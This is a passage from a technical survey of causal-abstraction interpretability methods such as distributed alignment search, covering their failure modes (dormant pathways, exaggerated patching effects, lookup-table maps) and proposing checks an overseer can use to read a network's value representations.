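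It therefore helps to report the smallest *k* that gives nearly the full effect, and *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used DAS for this purpose. Learned boundaries don't guarantee a small *k*. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), Boundless DAS selected 2,137 of 4,096 dimensions in one version of a model and 2,102 in another, for a variable that records only whether to carry a digit. Swapping that many dimensions could also transfer many finer distinctions.

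If another variable always changes with the intended one in the training pairs, DAS can find that variable instead. In *MIB*, DAS seemed to find the carried digit in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B when the two sums in each pair differed only in whether there was a carry, but it failed completely on random pairs. It had probably found the tens digit of the answer, which always changes with the carry in the first kind of pair. A good training set includes pairs in which other variables change independently, and pairs in which the swap should leave the output unchanged.

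Carefully matching each base with a source seems to matter less than using varied sources. Muratore and Mathis shuffled the pairs, and IIA fell by 0.07 points when they trained on the network's own probabilities and by 1.34 when they trained on correct answers. Limiting the variety of sources lowered IIA by 5.63 points.

Researchers also need to hold out some pairs for the final score. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* used 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for choosing among results and 64 for evaluation. By Hoeffding's inequality, 64 independent pairs give a margin of error of about 0.17 at 95% confidence, which is too wide to detect rare failures.

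### Behaviour or value as the target

Most searches try to match behaviour, such as the answer to a question. *MIB* includes one task whose target is closer to a value readout. GPT-2 Small reads the sentences about Mary and John described earlier, and the coarse model predicts the difference between the logits of the two names as

0.048 + 2.005*P* + 0.768*T*.

*P* and *T* are normally 1. A swap changes *P* to −1 if it reverses the position of the repeated name, and *T* to −1 if it reverses which name is repeated. With DAS, the mean squared error was 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 when swapping whole attention heads. Taking square roots gives a typical DAS error of about 1.5, but reversing *T* changes the prediction by only about that much (2 × 0.768). So DAS did better than swapping whole heads, but the coarse model still predicts this readout poorly.

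In the vault, the choice of target changes which direction DAS finds. Suppose the network's state has two coordinates, one for whether there is an object and one for whether there is a genuine diamond. The genuine diamond is then (1, 1), the replica (1, 0) and the empty vault (0, 0). The camera prediction depends only on the first coordinate. The value readout is 0.2 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, which gives the familiar 1, 0.2 and 0. We worked out which single direction DAS would choose for three targets, using squared error for the two value targets:

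| Target of the search | Direction found | Value after copying from a genuine diamond into an empty vault | Value after copying from a replica into an empty vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera prediction | first coordinate only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Overseer's values (1 for "occupied", 0 for "empty") | nearly equal mix of both | about 1 | about 0.5 |
| Network's own value on the source | mix in the ratio 0.2 to 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

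In the first row, the search gets every camera prediction right. But copying "occupied" from a genuine diamond gives the empty vault the value of a replica, because the second coordinate keeps its base value of 0. The search had no reason to include that coordinate. (Other directions close to this one would also get every camera prediction right.)

Using the overseer's values as the target fixes this for genuine diamonds. Replicas are rare, so both coordinates change together in most of the pairs used for the search, and the search finds a direction that mixes them almost equally. Copying from a replica then gives about 0.5, which matches neither the network's value for a replica nor the overseer's.

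The last row follows the approach of Muratore and Mathis and reproduces the network's value for every source. This is the best way to find where the network represents value, but a perfect score here doesn't support the overseer's preferences, because the target for a replica was 0.2 and the overseer gives every occupied vault a value of 1. Testing those preferences requires comparing the network's readout with 1.

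## Checking that the variable found is one the network uses

DAS adjusts its directions until the patched network gives the right outputs. This can work because the network stores the coarse variable along those directions, or because patching them produces an effect that the network never produces by itself. IIA is high in both cases, so an overseer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

### Directions that open a dormant pathway

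Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem in a network with three hidden units. Given an input *x*, the units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals *x*. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, which means it could change the output but is always 0. Only the third passes the input to the output.

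Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the coarse model predicts an output of 5 after the swap. Copying the third unit gives this result, but so does patching along a direction that weights the first two units equally and ignores the third. The first unit differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the patch spreads this difference over both units, changing the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100% even though the direction excludes the unit that carries the signal. The patch uses variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit, which changes the output. If we instead copy the first two units in full, the state becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

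Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They patched between sentences that differ only in which name comes first, and used DAS to find a single direction that would make the model predict the wrong name. They searched two places in layer 8. One was the MLP, a block that processes each token separately and that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The other was the residual stream, the running total that every block reads from and adds to.

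| What the patch copies | MLP: fall in log odds | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: fall in log odds | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that direction that later computations read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Everything at the location | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The log odds compare the right name with the wrong one, so a fall of 100% would remove the preference for the right name. In the MLP, patching one direction cuts the preference almost in half, while copying all of the MLP's activations slightly strengthens it. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when its disconnected part is removed. In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects, as we would expect if the model stores the order of the names there.

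An MLP has many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions can't affect anything later in the network. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect misleading directions in most MLP layers between two components that communicate a variable.

### Whether these directions are illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion", arguing that activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect later layers, so a faithful direction will usually contain some of this variation. Even the third unit of the small network is partly disconnected in this sense, because raising it by 2 while lowering the second unit by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of the third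 unit's direction, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so the check would reject the one direction that everyone agrees is right.

That result depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues do not rescale it afterward. They note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and say that this would make the problem worse. By our calculation, rescaling removes the problem, because the patch then gives exactly 5.

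But the check still doesn't work in this network. After rescaling, the misleading direction also gives 5, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is better than the third unit's 1.8. The output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, so once the disconnected part is removed, both directions are the same. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where later computations depend on hundreds of dimensions.

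Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flips only 4.2% of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would cut the log odds by about half without changing the model's behaviour. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often carry the same signal, so a component that reliably shifts the log odds by half is important even if it can't flip the answer alone.

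The two groups agree on where the model stores the order of the names. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so a researcher using IIA would have avoided this particular mistake. An overseer who wants to know about preferences is more likely to make it, because log odds are one of the main value readouts, and the MLP direction looks important on that measure.

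Makelov and colleagues also found directions in GPT-2 XL that change a fact, for instance making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Again, the effect vanished without the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was learned from a single pair of facts. Such a search can support only a trivial coarse model, which always returns the source's answer, and the direction probably wouldn't work for other facts. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the result for names, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

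### Effects larger than the whole state's

A learned direction can also exaggerate a real effect. In the two-coordinate vault, the direction learned from the overseer's values was a nearly equal mix of the coordinates. Copying from a replica into an empty vault along that direction gave a value of about 0.5. Copying the replica's entire state gives only 0.2, because it puts the network in the replica state.

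The part has a larger effect than the whole because the rest of the state has a negative effect. With an exactly equal mix, the patch moves the state from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which has an effect of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The replica is at (1, 0), so the patch leaves out a change of (0.5, −0.5), which has an effect of 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. The two effects add up to 0.2, the effect of the whole change.

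Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that this holds in general, to first order. Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let *w* be the gradient of the output measure, which describes how quickly that measure changes as the state moves in each direction. Copying along a direction *d* of length 1 changes the state by (*d*·Δ)*d*, so it changes the output by about

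(*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ).

Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to *w*·Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number. "To first order" means treating the output as a linear function of the state, which is exact in the vault but only approximate in a language model.

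The usual loss for DAS, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a larger effect until the model is nearly certain of the answer, so it favours directions with an excess. The largest effect comes from the direction halfway between *w* and Δ. If θ is the angle between them, and every pair of inputs has the same *w*, the largest effect is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times that of the whole state, with Δ averaged over the pairs. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle just before the output, in tasks with two possible answers, and its median was 79.7°. The formula then gives a factor of about 3.3. A dormant pathway can arise at the extreme of 90°, where copying the whole state does nothing but copying part of it still has an effect.

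They trained DAS on up to 90 tasks in each of fourteen models. Copying the whole of the last state before the output must reproduce the source run's output, so an effect larger than that is too large. DAS trained with cross-entropy had too large an effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. They then changed only the loss, to a squared error with the source run's log odds as the target. Starting from the same directions, DAS learned effects that differed from the whole state's by a median of 3.0%.

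DAS also had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations in the six smallest models. One such location was the verb in film reviews, at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Copying the whole state there moved the answer 9% as much as switching the entire review did, while copying only the DAS direction moved it 86% as much. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, though most of these changes were small.

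Much of the excess inside the models came through attention. Patching along a learned direction can make the last word attend more to the patched word, even where copying the whole state would not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed attention at its base-run values, 58% of the excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

Inside a network, the new loss also needs the right target. Training with a squared error against the full effect of switching the input still produced an excess at most locations, because a single location usually carries only part of that effect. When the target was instead the effect of patching the whole state at the same location, the learned effect came close to it.

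When tested on new inputs, distributed alignment search (DAS) still had a larger effect than patching the whole state. On a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities, this happened in 223 of the 224 cases where any direction could have a larger effect. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) often doesn't show this difference, because it measures only whether the answer flips, not how strongly the patch favors the new answer. In 317 cases where the patch was made just before the output, DAS and whole-state patching both got every pair right even though their effects differed.

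One alternative explanation is that whole-state patching understates the variable's effect because it also copies a second variable that works against it. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on sentences with singular or plural subjects. The original pairs also changed the noun, for example from "senators" to "minister", so they built new pairs that changed only the noun's number. The median excess stayed about the same. An overseer should still prefer pairs that differ only in the variable of interest, because on other pairs whole-state patching can fail by copying too much, as it does in the multiple-choice tasks.

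When a direction has a larger effect than the whole state, we can't infer the size of the network's own response from the size of the learned effect. In the vault, the search would have led the overseer to believe that the network values a replica at 0.5 instead of 0.2, which is closer to the value of a genuine diamond. The excess doesn't prove that the direction is wrong, since the residual-stream direction in GPT-2, which passed Makelov and colleagues' other checks, also has one.

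### Maps flexible enough to fit any coarse model

DAS only rotates the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more flexible maps, such as the non-linear ones in the benchmark competition. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction, the test accepts every coarse model that solves the task. Their proof makes five assumptions:

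- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each coarse variable a place, in the right order, with at least one unit per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds a reversible map that converts the activations in each layer to new coordinates. Each coordinate has a different value for every state that a real input produces, so any one coordinate identifies the input. Each coarse variable is assigned one coordinate, and the variable's value can be looked up from that coordinate.

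Swapping a coordinate between two inputs creates a combination that no input produces. The map can translate this combination back into any unused activations, so the proof chooses activations from which the later layers give the answer the coarse model predicts. Enough suitable activations always exist, because there are uncountably many of them and only countably many combinations. The map works like a lookup table of the right answers to every swap, and the network supplies little more than a way to identify the input and a way to produce each output.

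Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice, using a reversible neural network instead of a rotation. On the hierarchical equality task, the score for the two equalities no longer fell in the third layer, where almost nothing was found in the original DAS experiment. The scores therefore couldn't be used to tell where the network makes its comparisons. The flexible map also reached over 80% IIA on an untrained network.

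They repeated this with Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John, with the order of the names as the coarse variable. IIA reached 100% in untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training. When the map was a rotation, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

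The perfect scores on untrained models depended on test sentences reusing names from the training sentences. When the two sets had no names in common, even the flexible maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the flexible map still reached 100%, and the rotation scored reasonably well.

This result suggests how to answer the triviality proof. The proof shows that a suitable map exists for a known set of inputs, but not that anyone could learn it from some of those inputs and use it on the rest. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that questions about what a system computes are best explored in connection with generalization and prediction. By that standard, a lookup table doesn't explain what a system computes, because it can't be used to predict the result of a swap that isn't already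 in it.

A researcher can also restrict the maps in advance, for instance to rotations. Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the triviality result, but they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, and they leave the choice to the researcher's judgement in each case. The search misses variables that the network stores in a curved or otherwise complicated form if the restriction is too tight, and succeeds everywhere if it's too loose.

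We think rotations with few dimensions are the better default for an overseer. If a search with them fails, the overseer still doesn't know whether the network uses the variable, but a lookup table that passes the test could lead the overseer to rely on preferences the network doesn't have. Rotations don't fully prevent this mistake, because the excess effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured require only a single direction.

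### Searching an untrained network

A network with random weights has learned nothing about the task, so any score above chance must come from the search or from accidents of the network's structure. Repeating the search on such a network, with the same kind of map and amount of training data, shows how much of the original score the method could have produced by itself. This is a stricter control than the random rotations used with Alpaca, because those rotations aren't trained and so don't show what a search can achieve.

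The researchers who introduced DAS also tried it on random networks, and Sutter and colleagues cite their paper as evidence that the method sometimes scores above chance there. *CausalGym*, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, reports that DAS finds effects at every stage of training, even in a newly initialized model. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of the GPT-2 MLP with random matrices and found a direction with a stronger effect than the one in the table, which is good evidence that the trained MLP wasn't responsible for the effect in the table.

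As Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, the control tests whether a trained network gives a larger effect than an untrained one, but not whether the trained network produces the effect at a particular location. A search might do much better on the trained network because the variable matters somewhere in it, and still exaggerate the variable's effect at the location being tested.

### States the network never produces

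Most of these failures involve activations that no input would produce. In the small copying network, the second unit is always 0 until the patch sets it to 2. In the vault, the patch from a replica produces (0.5, 0.5), although the only real states are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The lookup table relies entirely on states that no input would produce.

Even a patch that involves no learning can create an unnatural state by combining parts that never occur together. In the language model Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the whole state at a review's adjective and verb but not at its other words. In two layers, this moved the answer about 20% further than switching the entire review did. So whole-state patching is not a perfect reference either, except where every path from the input to the output passes through the patched states.

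Not all unnatural states are a problem. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz's summary of *Addressing divergent representations* (2025), Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergences, which lie in directions that don't affect the network's behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways and cause normally dormant changes in behaviour.

Whether a divergence is harmless can depend on which output we measure. Suppose we copy only the vault's second coordinate from a case with a genuine diamond into a case with an empty vault. The result is (0, 1), which would mean there is a genuine diamond but no object. The camera prediction is still "no object", so the divergence is harmless for a claim about the camera. But the value readout rises from 0 to 0.8, which is not the value of any real state. An overseer who has checked a patch against the camera therefore has to check it again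 before using it to measure value.

Checking patched activations along the directions that later parts of the network use is more informative than checking only that their size is normal. Copying along a direction never moves the state further than copying the whole state would, so the change can look modest and still activate a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues checked the relevant direction for the MLP in GPT-2. The MLP's output along that direction normally depended only weakly on which name came first, but after the patch the dependence was strong and had the opposite sign.

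### Several coarse models for one network

More than one variable may pass all these checks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows that several coarse models can fit the same network, and that one coarse model can fit several parts of it.

The copying network is a simple example. Makelov and colleagues note that if we describe its hidden layer in rotated coordinates, the misleading direction takes over the role of the third unit, and the other two coordinates become a new pair, one disconnected and one dormant. Both descriptions fit the network's behaviour equally well. We prefer the original one because it matches the units the network was built from. Wu and colleagues also regard both descriptions as valid abstractions. Makelov and colleagues' original paper had already noted that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an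 MLP and the residual stream. We then have more reason to prefer one description, because of the model's physical structure.

Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that they had trained to follow known algorithms. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the second pair matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs both match, then whether the second and third both match, and outputs "true" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the second pair matches, then whether the first or third does, and outputs "true" if both checks succeed. The researchers trained one network to follow each algorithm.

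In the second layer, rotations identified the right algorithm for both networks. The wrong algorithm still scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second, which could look like partial success to someone who had tested only that algorithm. With flexible maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks.

Having several valid coarse variables is less of a problem for stating preferences than for explaining the network. If two variables pass the test exactly, and the outputs tested include the value readout, the overseer can state preferences over either one and reproduce the network's values on the tested interventions. The choice between them still matters for untested interventions.

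### An order for the checks

We suggest the following order, which starts with decisions that have to come before the search.

1. **Choose the maps and the rival coarse models in advance.** Limiting the search to rotations with few dimensions would have excluded Sutter and colleagues' lookup tables. Including the rival algorithm would have shown that a score of 0.75 can belong to the wrong one.
2. **Test on new content.** The test inputs should contain names, objects and sentence forms that the search never saw. This would have caught the perfect scores in untrained Pythia models, and probably the directions learned from a single pair of facts. It wouldn't have caught the MLP direction in GPT-2, nor most of the excess effects.
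3. **Repeat the search on an untrained network.** This would have caught the score of over 80% on hierarchical equality. Randomizing only the component under study did expose the MLP direction.
4. **Copy the whole state at the same location.** This check takes only a few runs per pair and no training, and it should use pairs that differ only in the variable of interest. The overseer should compare the value readout as well as IIA. It would have caught the MLP direction (46.7% against −8%), the exaggerated effect at the verb (86% against 9%) and the inflated value of a replica (0.5 against 0.2).
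5. **If there is an excess, change the target of the search.** Training the direction to match the effect of whole-state patching removes most of the excess. The overseer can then see whether the direction still distinguishes the coarse values.
6. **Remove the part of the direction that later layers can't read.** In GPT-2, this reduced the MLP direction's effect from 46.7% to 13.5% and barely changed the one in the residual stream. In the copying network it would have caught nothing.
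7. **Compare the patched states with natural ones.** The comparison should cover the directions that affect the value readout. It would have caught the second unit of the copying network, which is never 2 on a real input, and the vault that holds a genuine diamond but no object.

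## Testing for finer distinctions inside one coarse value

A variable that passes every check in the last section can still miss differences among the states it groups together. The most direct way to look for them is a within-cell swap, an interchange intervention whose base and source share a coarse value but differ in fine state. The swap doesn't change the coarse variable, so the coarse model predicts no effect.

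In the vault, the overseer can take a run with a genuine diamond as the base and one with a replica as the source, both of which have the coarse value "occupied". Copying the replica's state into the base leaves the camera prediction at "object" but lowers the value readout from 1 to 0.2, and the reverse swap raises it from 0.2 to 1. If no swap within a cell changed the readout, the readout would be constant on that cell, as preferences over the coarse variable require.

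The overseer doesn't have to choose a value for "occupied" first, because a within-cell swap test only compares the network's readout before and after the swap.

### Choosing what to swap

The test needs pairs that combine a genuine diamond with a replica, but only 3.6% of randomly drawn pairs do (2 × 0.90 × 0.02), so collecting 100 of them would take about 2,800 draws. Averages also hide large changes. Over random pairs of occupied vaults, the average absolute change in the readout is 0.034, but the largest is 0.8. The signed average is zero because swaps in opposite directions cancel out. We would report absolute changes and always include the largest.

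An overseer who knows about replicas can pair them with genuine diamonds. One who has never thought of replicas can run the network normally on many inputs, sort the inputs in each cell by their value readout, and swap between the top and bottom of each list. In the vault, 149 ordinary inputs have a 95% chance of including at least one replica. The swaps are still necessary in a real network, because two inputs can differ in value for reasons unrelated to the location under study. Sorting can also miss a difference at that location if something else in the inputs cancels it.

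The swap should copy the whole state at the location, at least at first. In the two-coordinate version of the vault, a search based on the camera prediction found only the first coordinate, which records whether an object is present. Genuine diamonds are at (1, 1) and replicas at (1, 0), so copying the first coordinate between them changes nothing, and the test would pass however the network used the second coordinate.

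Copying the whole state has the opposite risk, because it also transfers every other difference between the inputs. A useful baseline is to swap states between inputs that match on every distinction the overseer suspects, such as two genuine diamonds filmed at different times. If those swaps move the readout as much as swaps with a replica do, the difference between genuine and replica doesn't explain the effect.

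IIA would miss small effects here because it counts only changes of answer. Muratore and Mathis instead measure how a network distributes probability over a fixed list of answers. When a swap shouldn't matter, their target is the distribution from before the swap. Applied within a cell, this measure would detect a drop in the probability of "object" from 0.95 to 0.60, even though the answer is still "object".

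### An entailment variable made of two words

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* gives the clearest example of hidden structure in a variable with a perfect score. Its second experiment tested BERT on MoNLI, a benchmark that pairs a premise with a hypothesis differing in one word. One word is always more general than the other, and the network must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car". Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "People are not playing sitars" does not entail "People are not playing instruments", because they may be playing other instruments.

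The researchers trained BERT until it made no mistakes, even on new examples. Their coarse model has two yes-or-no variables: whether the sentences contain a negation, and whether the premise's word entails the hypothesis's word. They ran DAS on the token that BERT uses for its final classification, which has 768 activations in each layer. At layer 9 of 12, IIA reached 100% with 256 dimensions for each variable. When the coarse model had only the entailment variable, 64 dimensions were enough to reach 100%.

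The "entails" cell contains taxi and car, sitar and instrument, and every other pair with the same relation. To find out whether the network keeps these pairs apart, the researchers split the entailment variable with a second rotation:

1. Freeze the first rotation, which picks out the *k* coordinates that hold entailment.
2. Learn a second rotation that mixes only those *k* coordinates with one another.
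3. Copy half of the resulting coordinates from the source. The other half, and the 768 − *k* coordinates outside the entailment variable, keep their base values.
4. Undo both rotations, finish the run, and compare the answer with a coarse model whose variable is the identity of one of the two words.

This differs from an entailment swap. Suppose the base has "tree" in the premise and "plant" in the hypothesis, the source has "pine" and "conifer", and neither contains a negation. Both pairs are in the "entails" cell, so swapping the entailment variable should leave the answer unchanged. But replacing only the base's hypothesis word with the source's gives "tree" and "conifer". A tree need not be a conifer, so the answer should change.

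BERT gave the predicted answer in 97% to 98% of such swaps. The researchers conclude that the apparent representation of entailment was a data structure holding two word identities. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, which explains the perfect score for entailment. Muratore and Mathis observe that IIA depends only on the coarse model's output, not on how the model computes it. A network that stores a relation can therefore get the same score as one that stores two words and computes the relation later.

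The second rotation is consistent with the original claim about entailment. That claim didn't cover these swaps, because setting only part of a coarse variable's cluster has no counterpart in the coarse model. But the swaps show that an overseer can't take a score of 100% as evidence that the network has discarded the finer states. If BERT had an objective that favoured taxis over other cars, the information it needed would be available inside the entailment variable.

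### The same split in an equality network

The researchers tried the same split on the network for hierarchical equality, which decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. They asked whether the variable for the first pair's equality contains the identity of the first object.

| Where the search looked | Equality network, layer 1 | BERT, layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer, for the coarse variable | 0.85–0.99 | 1.00 |
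| Whole layer, for the identity of one object or word | 0.49–0.52 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Inside the coarse variable, for the same identity | 0.50–0.51 | 0.97–0.98 |

The scores are interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the ranges cover variables of different sizes, and chance is about 0.5. The split fails completely in the equality network, so its equality variable doesn't appear to consist of representations of the two objects. In BERT, with 64 dimensions for the word in both cases, searching inside the entailment variable scored 0.97 and searching the whole layer scored 0.94. The wider search could have found the same directions but didn't, so starting from a coarse variable may make a finer one easier to find.

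We would not put too much weight on the size of the contrast. Like the paper's other DAS scores, these scores were measured on the training pairs and are the best of three runs. The search also had many more dimensions to work with in BERT, where the swapped half had 32 to 128, compared with at most 8 in the equality network. In the same paper, DAS scores on networks with random weights rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. Repeating the split on an untrained BERT would show how much of the 97% comes from the search.

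The BERT experiment also has only two possible answers. The swaps show that half of the variable identifies a word well enough to get its relation to another word right. It could do that without a separate state for every word. A split can only reveal distinctions that affect the output being scored, so in the vault, the overseer would have to score the value readout to discover the coordinate that marks a genuine diamond.

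### The sum behind a month

Large language models can also represent a finer quantity than the category they answer with. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, which suggested that Llama might answer by moving six steps around it. That method would produce only the month, February, and no finer quantity.

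Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds months as ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. Sums of 9, 21 and 33 all correspond to September, so the coarse value "September" contains three finer states.

To tell these states apart, the researchers moved them into a different task. They used DAS to find two subspaces that hold the answer at layer 18, one for questions about months and one for sums such as "6+8=". Within the two subspaces combined, they then copied the state from a month question into an addition prompt. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, even though their answer is the same month. If Llama had stored only the month, both questions would have had the same effect.

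After the swap, Llama produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by 100 (114 instead of 14). The swap never made a month more likely. Even when Llama had answered the month question wrongly, as with "twenty months after October", it produced the right sum after the swap 63% of the time.

The distinction also affects how Llama answers questions about months:

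| Sum | Accuracy on month questions |
|---|---|
| 1–12 | 100% |
| 13–24 | 68.1% |
| 25–36 | 30.8% |

These figures alone don't show whether the errors come from adding the numbers or from converting the sum to a month. When the researchers copied states from addition prompts into month questions, accuracy again fell as the sum grew, closely matching Llama's ordinary errors. At least some of the difficulty is therefore in the conversion. A coarse model whose only variable is the correct month can't account for this, since it treats sums of 9 and 21 as the same state.

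An overseer could easily have missed all of this. The researchers trained DAS only on questions that Llama answers correctly, and the resulting variable for the output month scored 85.2% on new pairs, which does not reveal the sums. The result also depends on the layer. For questions about the time of day, copying the state at a middle layer revealed the sum, while copying it at a late layer transferred the hour after conversion to the 24-hour clock.

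Copying the state from a weekday question into an addition prompt gave numbers consistently 4 higher than expected with Monday counted as 1. The researchers adjusted for this shift but don't claim to understand how Llama numbers the days. A test that accepted only the expected sums would have missed the finer quantity, so we recommend looking at everything a within-cell swap changes before checking for a particular effect.

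### Separating the attributes of a city

A related test is whether a method can separate the attributes of one entity. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this, and several of the experiments above use its questions about cities. A method must find a variable for one attribute, such as a city's continent, and gets two scores. The first is how often copying the variable changes the answer to a question about that attribute as expected. The second is how often the answers to questions about the city's other attributes stay the same.

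Continent is a coarse version of country. Suppose we copy the continent variable's value from a question about Berlin into one about Paris. Both cities are in Europe, so this is a within-cell swap, and Llama should still place Paris in France. If it answers "Germany", the supposed continent variable also carries information about the country.

In the original experiments on Llama2-7B, intervening on the directions DAS had found for the continent also changed the model's answer about the city's time zone 62% of the time. DAS's training rewarded the intended change but did not penalize others. When Huang and colleagues also rewarded it for leaving other attributes alone, its average score on the two goals rose from 56.5% to 60.1% on new entities, and from 57.3% to 65.6% on new wordings. These averages cover cities and the benchmark's four other kinds of entity, such as verbs and occupations.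 For cities, country and language remained hard to separate, as did latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with these pairs, which suggests that the model stores the attributes in each pair together.

*MIB* includes three of the attributes and balances its questions so that half of the swaps should change the answer and half should not. A swap that does nothing would therefore score about 50%. These are the results for the best layer:

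| Variable | DAS, Gemma-2-2B | Whole state, Gemma-2-2B | DAS, Llama-3.1-8B | Whole state, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 85% | 62% | 83% | 62% |
| Language | 70% | 56% | 70% | 57% |
| Country | 67% | 57% | 64% | 53% |

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) also finds that the coarsest attribute is the easiest to isolate, using a newer method that divides the space of activations into regions, each with a centre and its own directions of local variation. Swapping only the centres in Gemma-2-2B gave 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country. But across the benchmark's tasks, some causal variables showed up only as local variation. Two states in the same region can therefore differ in a way that the network uses.

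These scores average over all pairs of cities, including pairs on different continents. Country determines continent, so if we give Paris Tokyo's continent but keep its country as France, we describe a city that can't exist. A low score may then reflect this contradiction instead of a badly chosen variable. Pairs on the same continent don't have this problem, and we think an overseer should score them separately.

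### Distinctions that are stored, used or valued

Finer distinctions inside a cell are almost inevitable in a large network, and most of them do no harm to the overseer's preferences. What matters is how far their effects reach:

| Finer distinction | Can a probe read it? | Does a within-cell swap change behaviour? | Does a within-cell swap change the value readout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only stored | yes | no | no |
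| Affects behaviour but not the objective | usually | yes | no |
| Affects the objective | usually | sometimes | yes |

A finer distinction rules out preferences over the coarse variable only if it affects the objective, and only the value readout reliably identifies such distinctions. The replica, for example, affects the objective but not the camera prediction.

Other distinctions affect only behaviour. Suppose a genuine diamond can be on the left or the right of the vault, and the network values both positions equally. If the predicted footage shows the position, swapping one position for the other changes the footage but leaves the readout at 1. The overseer's value for "occupied" is still right for both positions, but a coarse model that omits position will mispredict the footage.

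Researchers usually use probes to find out what a network stores. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well just by memorizing word identities, and that researchers check for this by training a second probe on randomly assigned labels. It also describes how Elazar and colleagues test whether the network uses what the probe found, by removing the directions the probe reads and measuring how much the network's performance changes.

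*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) applies this kind of test to small networks trained on sequences of brackets. A probe's estimate of nesting depth correlated at 0.67 with the true depth, but removing that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. The networks did need to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket.

Further interventions in the same study showed that the directions for nesting depth help determine where the second layer attends, so the networks use this information even though they can do without it. Removing information can fail to reveal such a role if the network has another way to get the answer. A swap is more likely to reveal it because it supplies a wrong value instead of none, but another copy of the right value elsewhere can still hide the effect.

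When a within-cell swap changes the readout, the overseer must still work out which distinction is responsible. Huang and Chang point out that patching shows which activations influence a prediction, but not whether they carry the relevant information or pass on some intermediate signal. Probes are useful here. If the states that raise the readout all contain genuine diamonds and the states that lower it all contain replicas, the overseer knows how to split the cell.

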